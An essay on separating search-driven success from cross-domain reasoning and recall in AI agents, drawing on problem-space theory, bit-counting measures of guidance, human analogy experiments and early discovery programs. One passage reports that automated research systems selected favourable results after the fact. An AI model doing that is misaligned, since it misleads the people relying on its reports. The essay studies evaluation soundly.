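# Telling search-driven success from cross-domain reasoning in AI agents

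## What search, reasoning and recall mean, and why the line is one of degree

AI agents are programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps, running code, reading documents and revising earlier attempts. During 2026, people working with these agents obtained new results. In July, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its derivatives meet a simple condition.

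A result of this kind can come from directed reasoning, where the agent works out why an approach should succeed. It can also come from trying very many candidates against a good test, or from material the model absorbed in training. People disagreed about this well before 2026. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted a long dispute over whether language models make discoveries of their own, and expressed doubt that an indisputable breakthrough would come soon. The breakthroughs came within about a year, but people still dispute how the agents arrive at them.

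### One result with three possible histories

Suppose a laboratory has forty blood samples, of which at most two are infected. To use fewer tests, the staff mix portions of several samples into pools and test the pools. A design is a table showing which samples go into which pools, and it works if every possible set of infected samples produces a different pattern of positive pools. There are only 821 such sets (none infected, one infected, or two), so a short program can check any design against all of them. Suppose an agent returns a working design with fewer pools than any that specialists in blood testing know.

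The agent may have generated a billion tables and kept the one that passed. It may have worked out that telling infected sets apart resembles telling messages apart on a noisy line, then adapted an error-correcting code from communications engineering to pools. Or it may have recalled the design from an old engineering report in the model's training data. In each case, the laboratory receives the same table and the program accepts it.

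Search means producing many candidates and keeping those that pass a check, and going through a billion tables is its plainest form. The proposer, today usually a language model, generates the candidates. The checker is the automatic test that accepts, rejects or scores them. The scaffold is the program around both that prompts the model, runs its tools and organises its attempts. Search becomes guided search when a model or rule makes promising candidates more likely to come up. Fitting a method from coding theory to blood samples is an example of cross-domain reasoning. Recall is reproducing a design or a link that was already in the training data or the literature.

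### Reasoning as a kind of search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, did not treat reasoning and search as opposites. In their account, having a problem means having a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes this process as taking place in a problem space, which contains every possible configuration in a domain (in chess, every arrangement of pieces on the board), including an initial state and a goal state. Operators turn one state into another, and constraints limit the permitted moves. Most problem spaces are far too large to search state by state, so a solver needs heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it towards promising states without guaranteeing a solution.

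A crude method for solving AX + B = CX + D is to generate numbers and substitute each one for X. A better method subtracts CX and then B from both sides, because those steps preserve the solution and bring the equation closer to the form "X equals something". This is also a search, with a start, a goal and a choice of moves, but it never makes a wrong move. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because they never considered most bad moves.

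If they are right, the answer will nearly always be "both" when an evaluator (here always a person who assesses an agent) asks whether a result came from search or from reasoning. It is more useful to ask how much of the selecting the proposer did before a candidate reached the checker, and how much it left to the checker. That question has a numerical answer, at least in principle.

### The arithmetic of attempts

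If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Benchmark reports call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Suppose a random pooling table works once in a billion tries, and the agent's proposer produces a working one once in a thousand. The agent then has a 63% chance of finding at least one working design in a thousand attempts, and a 95% chance in about 3,000. A thousand random attempts would have about a one-in-a-million chance.

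Base-2 logarithms convert these figures to bits, with each halving of the possibilities counting as one bit. Picking one table out of a billion takes about 30 bits, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. The proposer improved the odds by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. The remaining factor of a thousand, about 10 bits, came from trying candidates and discarding those the checker rejected.

| How the agent got the design | Chance per attempt | Expected attempts | Bits from guidance | Bits from trial |
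|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trial | 1 in 10^9 | 10^9 | 0 | 30 |
| Guided search | 1 in 10^3 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| An argument that leads straight to it | close to 1 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Recall | close to 1 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because an agent that works out a design and an agent that remembers one both succeed straight away. Counting attempts can separate trial from guidance, but separating reasoning from recall takes other evidence, above all a check of the earlier literature.

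This way of counting is not an established measure, but similar measures exist. In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) compares an algorithm's chance of success per query with that of uniform random sampling and expresses the improvement in bits, which he calls "active information". He also proves that, for any fixed algorithm, the share of possible search problems on which it reaches a given success rate is at most the blind rate divided by that success rate. With the figures above, that limit is one problem in a million. Real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones, so the theorem does not limit what an agent can do in practice. It does mean that, to have 20 bits of guidance, the proposer must start with information about where solutions of this kind lie or acquire it during the search.

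William Dembski and Robert Marks developed active information in arguments for intelligent design, but the arithmetic does not depend on those arguments. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) illustrates active information with a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves random letters into a line of Shakespeare. Typing at random would need about 10^40 tries, while one version of the program needs about 728, a difference of roughly 124 bits. The program's proposer picks letters at random, and the guidance comes from the score, which rises with every correct letter.

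A checker that returns grades can therefore provide some of the guidance. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) used one external checker to compare several proposers, which wrote programs for discrete versions of derivatives that keep certain exact properties of the originals. Uniform random search produced 32 acceptable programs out of 240, or 13.3%. A language model that received the checker's full measurements produced 66 out of 120, or 55.0%, an advantage of about 2 bits. Without an archive of earlier candidates, the model reached only 16.7%, which did not differ significantly from random search. Most of the guidance therefore seems to have come from feedback during the work rather than from what the model knew beforehand. A generator built on expert knowledge reached 50.0%, close to the model's best result.

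*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) kept the proposer fixed and made the checker stricter, but the rules that survived did no better on held-out data. A later analysis of the same data suggested that the mix of candidates in the pool was what mattered. This is weak evidence, because the proposer had only half a billion parameters and the explanation came after the fact. Still, it is consistent with the fact that a checker can only keep candidates the proposer supplies.

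### The baseline depends on the description

The blind baseline is the weak point in all these calculations, because the blood-testing problem doesn't determine what it should be. One in a billion might be the success rate for tables filled with random zeros and ones. Putting every sample into exactly four randomly chosen pools might instead produce a working design once in ten thousand tries. Against that baseline, the same agent with the same success rate supplied only about 3 bits of guidance. The other 17 bits came from the description of the search space, which somebody had to choose.

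Active information uses the uniform distribution as its baseline. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) traces this choice to the principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat all possibilities as equally likely in the absence of relevant knowledge. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Other proposals have the same difficulty. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the size of the whole space, and converts the result to bits. This also requires a measure on the space, and one commenter objected that it leaves out the number of trials. The pooling design would score 30 bits under all three histories. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several such proposals, and its general setup also assumes a default distribution.

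Often the hard part of solving a problem is finding the right way to describe it. One example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They can't, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Finding this out by trying arrangements would take an extremely long time. Newell and Simon used this puzzle but cautioned that the solver may still be searching, only through representations of the problem instead of solutions. Cross-domain reasoning often shifts the search in this way. Once the agent treats blood pools as a coding problem, good designs are common among the options it considers, so it needs only a few trials. The number of trials doesn't show how hard it was to find that representation.

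Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) points out that the conditions on such a counterexample far outnumber the 120 coefficients of a general degree-seven polynomial in three variables, which makes it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The post then rebuilds the example from geometry, with fewer apparent coincidences. A search that started from the geometric description would presumably have had much better odds. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes the discovery to a mix of some learned intuition and extensive computational search. That seems plausible, but nobody can measure the proportions without a record of the attempts.

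Human creativity raises the same problem. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, measures how "sighted", or guided, an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the person was to produce it initially, how useful it is, and how far the person already knew it would be useful. Creativity is the product of originality, usefulness and surprise, where originality is one minus the initial likelihood and surprise is one minus the prior knowledge of usefulness. An idea with the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5 scores 0.25 for both sightedness and creativity, so it is as guided as it is blind. Simonton's example of partial sight is James Watson using models to fit together the bases of DNA. Watson knew that one of four pairings had to work but not which, and Chargaff's rules about the proportions of the bases would have narrowed the choice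 further.

Counting attempts does not measure the third number. If the right idea comes to mind at once but the person has no grounds for expecting it to work, Simonton calls it a lucky guess, and a success rate alone cannot distinguish it from expertise. Likewise, we cannot tell from an agent's high success rate whether it had any reason to expect success.

### Search inside a single chain of reasoning

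So far, "attempt" has meant a candidate that reaches the checker. The scaffold runs these attempts, and an evaluator with access to the logs can count them. But a model can also try, fail and start again within one long stretch of reasoning. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes both. Some methods build a tree of partial solutions outside the model and extend the promising branches, while others train the model on written records of searches until it produces such records itself.

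The difference affects how many attempts a model needs, because attempts inside a chain are not independent. A model with an 80% chance of getting each step right completes a forty-step argument about once in 7,500 independent tries. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, studied when a model that keeps its failed attempts in context can do better than repeated fresh starts. In their analysis, the model reflects after each failure, marks one step as wrong, and becomes less likely to repeat it. If the reflections mark the earliest mistake often enough, each one rules out everything that would have followed from that mistake, and the required number of attempts grows polynomially with the length of the argument instead of exponentially. If they catch only mistakes in the second half, the gain disappears. For a forty-step argument, the chance of a correct first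 step would not change through more than a million failures. The polynomial result also assumes that the model gives the correct next step some minimum probability at every point, so reflection cannot supply a step that the model would never propose.

A single answer in the log may follow a good deal of trial and error that left no written trace. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, examined a model that reasons in its internal states without producing text. They decoded those states at each step as the model answered multiple-choice questions, and found that it spread probability over several answers, settled on one, and in 32% of cases later moved away from it. When an evaluator credits a proposer with 20 bits of guidance, some of those bits may therefore come from trials the proposer ran internally.

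### Whether the origin matters

A sceptic can reply that if a design works, its history doesn't matter. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach similarly separated the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they test and defend it. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology and irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, applies Reichenbach's distinction to AI, arguing that a discovery needs evidence that people can evaluate, however it arose. The Jacobian counterexample meets that standard. In work dated one day after the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and their verification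 would be equally valid if the model had found the map by accident.

The sceptic is right about the truth of that result, but an evaluator usually wants to know what the agent will manage next, and that depends on how it found the result. Suppose the next problem has no quick program to check candidates, and each test takes a day in the laboratory. An agent that again needs a thousand attempts would take just under three years, running one test at a time. Blind trial, with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per test, would take about 2.7 million years. If an agent recalled its first design, that success is no evidence of whether it can solve a problem whose solution is not in the literature.

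The way a result was found can even bear on whether it is true, if the checker makes mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million, then from a billion blind candidates it will pass about a thousand bad ones along with the single good one, so an accepted result is probably false. From a thousand guided candidates, it will pass about one good one and almost never a bad one, so an accepted result is probably true. A complete proof avoids this problem, but most experimental work does not. Mo describes an evaluation that found faults in two automated research systems, such as selecting favourable results after the fact. The faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code from the whole process to detect them.

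## Experiments on analogy in people and in language models

When an agent solves a problem with a method from a distant field, an evaluator usually sees only the end of the process. Psychologists who study the same ability in people can also control what those people see beforehand. They give people a solved problem (the source) and then an unsolved one (the target) that has the same structure but looks different, and count how many carry the solution across. Because they decide who reads the source, they can estimate how many solutions depended on it. The best-known experiments of this kind suggest that people are much better at using a distant source than at thinking of one.

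### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, took their target problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet.

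The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all sides, but a large force would set off the mines planted in them. Small groups can pass safely, so the general divides the army into small groups that take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

In one experiment, 142 students worked from written booklets. One group received only the radiation problem, and 8% of them proposed converging rays. A second group first read the fortress story, with a note that it might give them some hints, and 76% of them proposed converging rays, though about a quarter of these answers were incomplete. A third group read about a general who splits up the army in the same way, but to stage an impressive parade, and 49% of them found the solution. Both stories contained the same solution, so the match between the fortress problem and the radiation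 problem must also have helped.

Far fewer people solved the problem when the experimenters left out the hint. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they thought was a recall test, with the fortress story between two unrelated ones. They then tried the radiation problem. Twelve of them also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 found it, and 2 of those 3 gave partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled the fortress story equally well. Most of the students without the hint remembered a story they could probably have used, but didn't think to use it. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

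An analogy can also suggest a solution that fails, so solutions found this way need checking like any others. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students made up their own plans for taking the fortress before they saw the radiation problem. Some had the general send small groups down a single road, one after another. Of these students, 42% later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the others. That plan fails because the healthy tissue in the path still receives as much radiation as the tumour.

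In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had participants read two source stories, one about the general and one about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once, and describe what the stories had in common. These participants solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read one relevant story and one unrelated one, both before a hint and when solutions found after the hint were included.

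*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) reports that 47% of students who read two relevant stories and compared them solved the target problem before any hint, while only 16% did after reading both without comparing them. People who compare two stories seem to form a more general idea of the solution (a schema) that no longer depends on details such as armies or fires. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) regard such comparison as the best-supported way to encourage transfer between problems that share only their structure. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1983 study, from 2023, in which stating the common principle alongside a pair of stories clearly helped.

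The benefit of comparing stories was easily lost. Catrambone and Holyoak gave other students an unrelated half-hour questionnaire between the stories and the problem, and only 11% of those who had compared the stories then solved the problem without a hint. After a week the figure was 7%, no better than one would expect from people who had read nothing relevant. The experimenters got some transfer after a week, but only by combining three stories, detailed questions about the shared principle, and a problem reworded to make its similarity to the stories clearer.

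### What brings an analogy to mind

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory defines what the fortress and the tumour have in common. An analogy pairs each object in the source with one object in the target so that the relations among the source objects also hold among their partners. The objects need not be alike. People also prefer to map relations that form a connected system, especially one held together by higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. For example, "the hunter shoots at the hawk" relates two objects, but "the gift of feathers causes the promise of peace" is higher-order because it relates two events that are themselves relations.

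Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used stories built on these distinctions. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the matching analogy, a small country called Zerdia makes the world's smartest computers. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks it, but the missiles are badly aimed and miss. Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach some computers, and Gagrach promises never to attack again. The mapping goes like this:

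| Hawk story | Country story |
|---|---|
| Karla | Zerdia |
| The hunter | Gagrach |
| Feathers | Computers |
| Arrows without feathers | Badly aimed missiles |
| cause(give(Karla, feathers, hunter), promise-peace(hunter, Karla)) | cause(sell(Zerdia, computers, Gagrach), promise-peace(Gagrach, Zerdia)) |

The last row is the most important part of the analogy. A reader who stopped just before the end of the country story could use that row to predict the promise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this step inference projection, in which a part of the connected system that is present in the source but still missing from the target becomes a guess about the target. The radiation problem doesn't mention several paths to the tumour, but people who know the fortress story can infer them this way.

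A third story resembles the first only on the surface: it has a bird, a hunter and feathers, but a different causal structure. An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise of peace, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries her feathers.

Gentner and colleagues had 36 students read 32 stories. A week later the students read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other people rated from 1 to 5 how sound each match was, with soundness defined as how well one could predict the second story from the first. The two stories in every match had similar events, but the matches differed in what else the stories shared.

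| What the new story shared with the old one, besides similar events | Old story came to mind | Rated soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and the same causal structure | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| The same causal structure only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

People were far more likely to be reminded of an old story when a new one had similar characters, but this similarity had almost no effect on how sound they judged the match to be. Shared causal structure made them judge the match much sounder, though it barely affected whether they were reminded of the old story. In a further experiment, stories that shared similar objects but no events or causes still brought the old story to mind more often (17%) than true analogies did (7%). People therefore seldom recalled the matches they judged best.

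Gentner and colleagues modelled this with a program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". Its first stage quickly picks out stored cases with similar content, and its second stage compares their structure with the case at hand. If the model is roughly right, being reminded of something is a small guided search, with a crude filter followed by a more careful comparison, and a distant source fails because it never reaches the second stage.

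Structure may matter more for retrieval than these figures suggest. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested students who had read about the radiation problem in a psychology textbook three to seven days earlier. They were asked how to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb with lasers, without breaking the glass. Without a hint, 81% proposed converging lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks didn't cover the radiation problem. Lasers are much more like X-rays than armies are, which probably explains most of the difference from the earlier experiments. In the second experiment, though, both surface and structural features affected whether people thought of the source. Once the experimenters had pointed out the source, structure had the larger effect on whether people could use it.

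These participants were mostly students with no expertise in the problems. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied working scientists by sitting in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories. The biologists used analogies often, but most came from the same organism or a related one. They rarely drew comparisons with things outside biology, and used those mainly to explain ideas rather than to find them. This is roughly the pattern to expect if people recall things by surface similarity, although nearby fields are also more likely to contain a method that works. Expertise seems to help more with rejecting bad matches than with avoiding them. Gentner and colleagues cite a study by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of superficially similar problems but discarded them more quickly.

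People rarely solve a problem with an idea from a distant field, and they tend to take such a solution as a sign of insight. Whether an agent's solution of this kind deserves the same credit depends on which part of the process was hard for the agent.

### Separating retrieval from mapping and adaptation

In the blood-testing example, the first part is retrieving coding theory, which means the agent has to think of error-correcting codes while working on blood samples. The second part is mapping one problem onto the other, so that samples correspond to positions in a message, infections to errors, and pools to the checks that a receiver runs on the message.

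The match is not perfect, so the agent also has to adapt the method. Many codes use checks that record only whether the number of errors in a group is odd or even, so two errors in the same group cancel out, whereas a pool with two infected samples still tests positive. A table copied from such a code might fail, and the agent would need a design in which different sets of infected samples still produce different patterns. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat adaptation as a separate process from mapping for this kind of reason, since someone can see exactly what corresponds to what and still not have a solution.

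A hint like Gick and Holyoak's tells people that earlier material may help, but not which parts of it correspond to which parts of the new problem. Comparing hinted with unhinted groups therefore shows how much of the difficulty lay in thinking of the earlier material.

A simple calculation gives an estimate of how many people think of the source without a hint. Let b be the share of people who solve the target with no source, h the share who solve it with the source and a hint, and u the share who solve it with the source but no hint. Suppose a fraction r of the people given the source but no hint think of the source and then do as well as those given the hint, and the rest do as well as people who never saw the source. Then u = r·h + (1 − r)·b, so r = (u − b)/(h − b). The table applies this formula to the experiments above, with b set at 10%, about the highest rate earlier studies had found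 in people without a source.

| Experiment | Solved before or without a hint | Solved with a hint | Estimated share who thought of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gick and Holyoak: fortress story among two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% | 12% |
| Gick and Holyoak: fortress story alone | 41% | 76% | 47% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak: two stories, not compared | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak: two stories, compared | 47% | 68% | 64% |
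| Catrambone and Holyoak: two stories, compared, half-hour delay | 11% | 71% | 2% |

The groups had between 12 and 35 members, so these estimates are rough. The formula also assumes that a hint only brings the source to mind. In every row except the first, the hinted figure includes a second attempt at the problem, which may have helped by itself. The experimenters asked the students in the second row whether they had thought of using the story, and 47% said yes, which can be compared with the estimate for that row.

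Hints don't always help. Catrambone and Holyoak had another group read one relevant story and one unrelated story without comparing them. In that group, 25% solved the target problem before the hint, and the total rose to only 30% after it. Reminding these students of the relevant story made little difference, apparently because they hadn't taken in enough of it to apply it.

An evaluator can run the same comparison on an agent, and can repeat it far more often, because each fresh session starts with no memory of the last. The agent from the blood-testing example finds a working design once in a thousand attempts. If adding the sentence "error-correcting codes may help" raises its success rate to one in two, a 500-fold increase (about 9 bits), then nearly all of its difficulty lay in finding the source. If the rate stays close to one in a thousand, the agent can't use the source even when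 told what it is. More detailed hints, such as a list of what corresponds to what, would show whether mapping or adaptation was the obstacle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has used hints for a related purpose, to measure how hard a proof is to find.

The model must not have seen the published result in training, and the agent must not be able to look it up, or the unhinted runs will measure recall. The evaluator should also read the prompts from the original run. If the person using the agent mentioned coding theory, that run was hinted, and that person supplied the link between the fields.

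### The dispute over language models

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were among the first to compare a language model with people on a range of analogy tests. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, and the people were mainly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. One task was to work out the rules behind a three-by-three grid of digits and fill in the last cell. Another used strings of letters: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? (Most people answer i j k m.) The tests also included word analogies and stories from Gentner's research.

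GPT-3 did better than the students' average on the digit grids and the letter strings, where its odds of producing a correct answer were 1.9 and 1.8 times theirs. It did clearly worse on the stories, where its odds were about 0.4 times theirs. When the two stories came from different domains, its choices didn't differ significantly from chance. GPT-4 did better on the stories in early trials.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem in a small qualitative trial, and its answers followed the same pattern as people's. Given the problem alone, it proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the fortress story, it proposed converging rays, but when unrelated stories accompanied the fortress story, it went back to its first answer. When prompted to consider the earlier stories, it identified the fortress story as the relevant one and solved the problem.

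However, the materials were poorly suited to ruling out recall. Psychologists have printed the fortress story and the radiation problem together for decades, and textbooks explain the solution, so the story may have cued a passage from the training data. The first answer is informative because the solution was very probably in GPT-3's training data, yet the model didn't produce it when given the problem alone.

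Critics focused on the letter strings because alphabetical sequences are common in written text, so a model might continue them without grasping the rule. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore used an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters. In one alphabet, m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f. If q a h v changes to q a h m, the last letter has moved two places along, so k w b f should change to k w b t. GPT-3 maintained its accuracy on only two of six kinds of problem, while people continued to do well.

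Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger set of such tests on 263 people and on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people remained accurate with the altered alphabets, while the accuracy of all three models fell sharply. Both people and models did poorly on complex problems, even with the ordinary alphabet.

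They also varied the other tasks. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner of the digit grid did not affect people's performance but made the models' much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either. On the stories, the order of the two answers influenced the models' choices but not people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that an invented alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to count badly, so they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a few lines of code to look up the positions, then worked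 out the rule from those numbers. It solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. These results were not significantly different from people's and were much better than GPT-4's results without code.

Of GPT-4's 50 wrong answers, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the invented alphabet, which starts with x y l k w, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Such mistakes made up 46% of GPT-4's errors and a similar share of people's, 39%. GPT-4 also did about equally well on a newly invented alphabet, so it had not just memorised the published problems.

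The reply makes a good case that the drop on altered alphabets was not a general failure of analogy, but trouble with counting doesn't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. In their checks, the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, the main skill needed for the simplest problems. Moving the empty cell of a grid also doesn't obviously require more counting. When the empty cell is in the last place, a model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what it was trained to do. The models may have learned real rules that worked reliably only in familiar formats.

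These models are now several generations old, and current agents routinely write and run code, so testing them with an altered alphabet would probably reveal little. An evaluator can still change a problem's surface but keep its structure to see whether an agent depends on familiar wording. Webb and colleagues add in their reply that an agent may fail after such a change because it lacks some other skill the problem requires, which the evaluator should test separately.

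### When the source is not in the prompt

In nearly all of these tests, the model received the source and the target together. This was also true in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), where models of several families and sizes read a source story and chose which of two other stories was more analogous to it. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each of 18 stories. In one version, the model first wrote hints for itself, such as to look for a motive of revenge. Such a hint helps with mapping by pointing to the relation that matters. Unlike Gick and Holyoak's hint, it does not help with retrieval, because the model has already been given the stories it needs to compare.

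A better test of discovery would give the model only the target problem. The problem would have to be new to the model and require a method from a distant field, which the prompt could not name. The evaluator would then compare many runs without a hint to many runs with one. Among the trials above, the closest to this test is GPT-3's attempt at the radiation problem when given the problem on its own, but that was one model's answer to one famous puzzle.

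The human results are a poor guide to how such a test would turn out, because a language model has learned about many more fields than a person has. Most people know one or two fields well. Someone who tests blood and has never heard of error-correcting codes can't retrieve them, however good the cue. A model's training data covers nearly every field with a written literature, so the model has usually learned the source. It may still fail to retrieve the source when it's needed, as GPT-3's first answer to the radiation problem shows, but it usually doesn't face the obstacle that often stops people first, which is not knowing the source at all.

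A large memory also allows an agent to replace retrieval with exhaustive search. Suppose a scaffold has the model try each of 500 methods from all over science on the blood-testing problem, and error-correcting codes are on the list. If the model succeeds half the time once it has the right method, a single pass through the list gives it at least a 50% chance of a working design. The design would look like a striking connection between medicine and communications engineering, but the agent didn't need to see that the two problems were alike before trying the method. People could in principle do the same, but they would have to learn 500 methods first.

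The agent's memory may also contain the link between two fields, in which case the agent doesn't need to map or adapt anything. The distance between the fields is therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning in an agent than in a person. A large distance suggests that people would rarely have made the connection, but it reveals little about how the agent made it.

Good scores on analogy puzzles also don't establish that an agent can reason across domains in research. A letter-string problem places the source next to the target, describes both in the same notation, and usually needs a single rule with no adaptation. In research, somebody first has to describe the problem in a way that brings out its structure, and critics of early analogy programs objected that the programmers had done this by hand. Adapting the source idea to the new problem may then take many steps, most of which have nothing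 to do with the original similarity.

An agent's skill at the whole process doesn't show that it used that process on a particular occasion. It might have found the pooling design by trying tables at random, then noticed the resemblance to a code while writing up the result. Gick and Holyoak had the same difficulty with people. Some students pointed out correspondences between the fortress and the tumour, but the experimenters couldn't tell whether these had led to the solution or only justified it afterwards.

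One student in their first experiment proposed converging rays as soon as he had read the radiation problem. When asked how he got the idea, he described an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs with lasers from several angles, which later inspired Holyoak and Koh's light-bulb problem. When asked about the fortress story, he also correctly explained how it paralleled the radiation problem. The experimenters had chosen the fortress story themselves, watched him work and questioned him straight afterwards, but they still could not tell which analogy had given him the answer.

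## Disputes over earlier discovery programs

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, researchers built several programs that made or repeated scientific discoveries using rules written by hand. The researchers could read every rule and record every step, but people still argued about how much of the work the programs had done and how much the people around them had done. They seldom disputed that the results were correct.

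### DENDRAL and the chemists' rules

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures how heavy they are. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that didn't match.

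For example, seven structures share the formula C4H10O: four alcohols and three ethers. Suppose the spectrum has a strong peak at mass 31. The whole molecule has mass 74, so it must have lost a piece of mass 43. Chemists know that molecules of this kind tend to break at the bond next to the carbon that holds the oxygen. Only two of the seven would leave a fragment of mass 31 by breaking there, so a program with that rule can discard the other five. It would need another rule or measurement to choose between the last two.

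Larger formulas allow far more structures than a person can list reliably. Lenat's *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on a later discovery program, reports that DENDRAL often found structures missing from lists that chemists had published as complete, but Lenat classed this as problem solving rather than discovery. Credit is fairly easy to divide here because every step could be inspected. The program searched thoroughly, and chemists supplied the question and the rules for excluding structures.

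### AM's route from sets to numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote his first discovery program, AM, at Stanford in the mid-1970s. He gave it no particular problem to solve. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as deletion and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and attached reasons to them. AM ranked the tasks by their reasons and worked on the top one. Other heuristics built new concepts from old ones or scored how interesting a concept was.

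AM's best-known run led from sets to numbers. Haase partly rebuilt AM and its successor, then traced the steps of that run in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Lenat had supplied a test of whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test of whether they have the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then built a function that makes any two lists of the same length equal by replacing every element with the symbol T. For example, (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists, which retain only their length, "Numbers".

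AM next restricted its existing operations to the new lists, which gave it addition and multiplication. It found the primes by singling out the factorisations that consist of exactly two numbers. It then restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is usually stated as every even number above 2 being the sum of two primes.

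Haase objected to the step that produced numbers. AM had a particular list, (T, T, T), but no concept of the class of all lists with three elements. Lenat made that connection by choosing the name. CANONIZE could also recognise only a few kinds of grouping, fixed in its code, and couldn't work on the concepts it produced. It succeeded only once, on the most important step of the run, which makes it hard to distinguish from a hint.

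Lenat's chapter *Evaluating AM* (1979) gives an unusually full count of AM's output, which included about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged that a mathematician might have considered about 130 of them, and that about two dozen were significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers", such as the set of even primes, which contains only 2. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), Lenat had said that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. Readers could not have told from that summary that only about one new concept in eight was significant.

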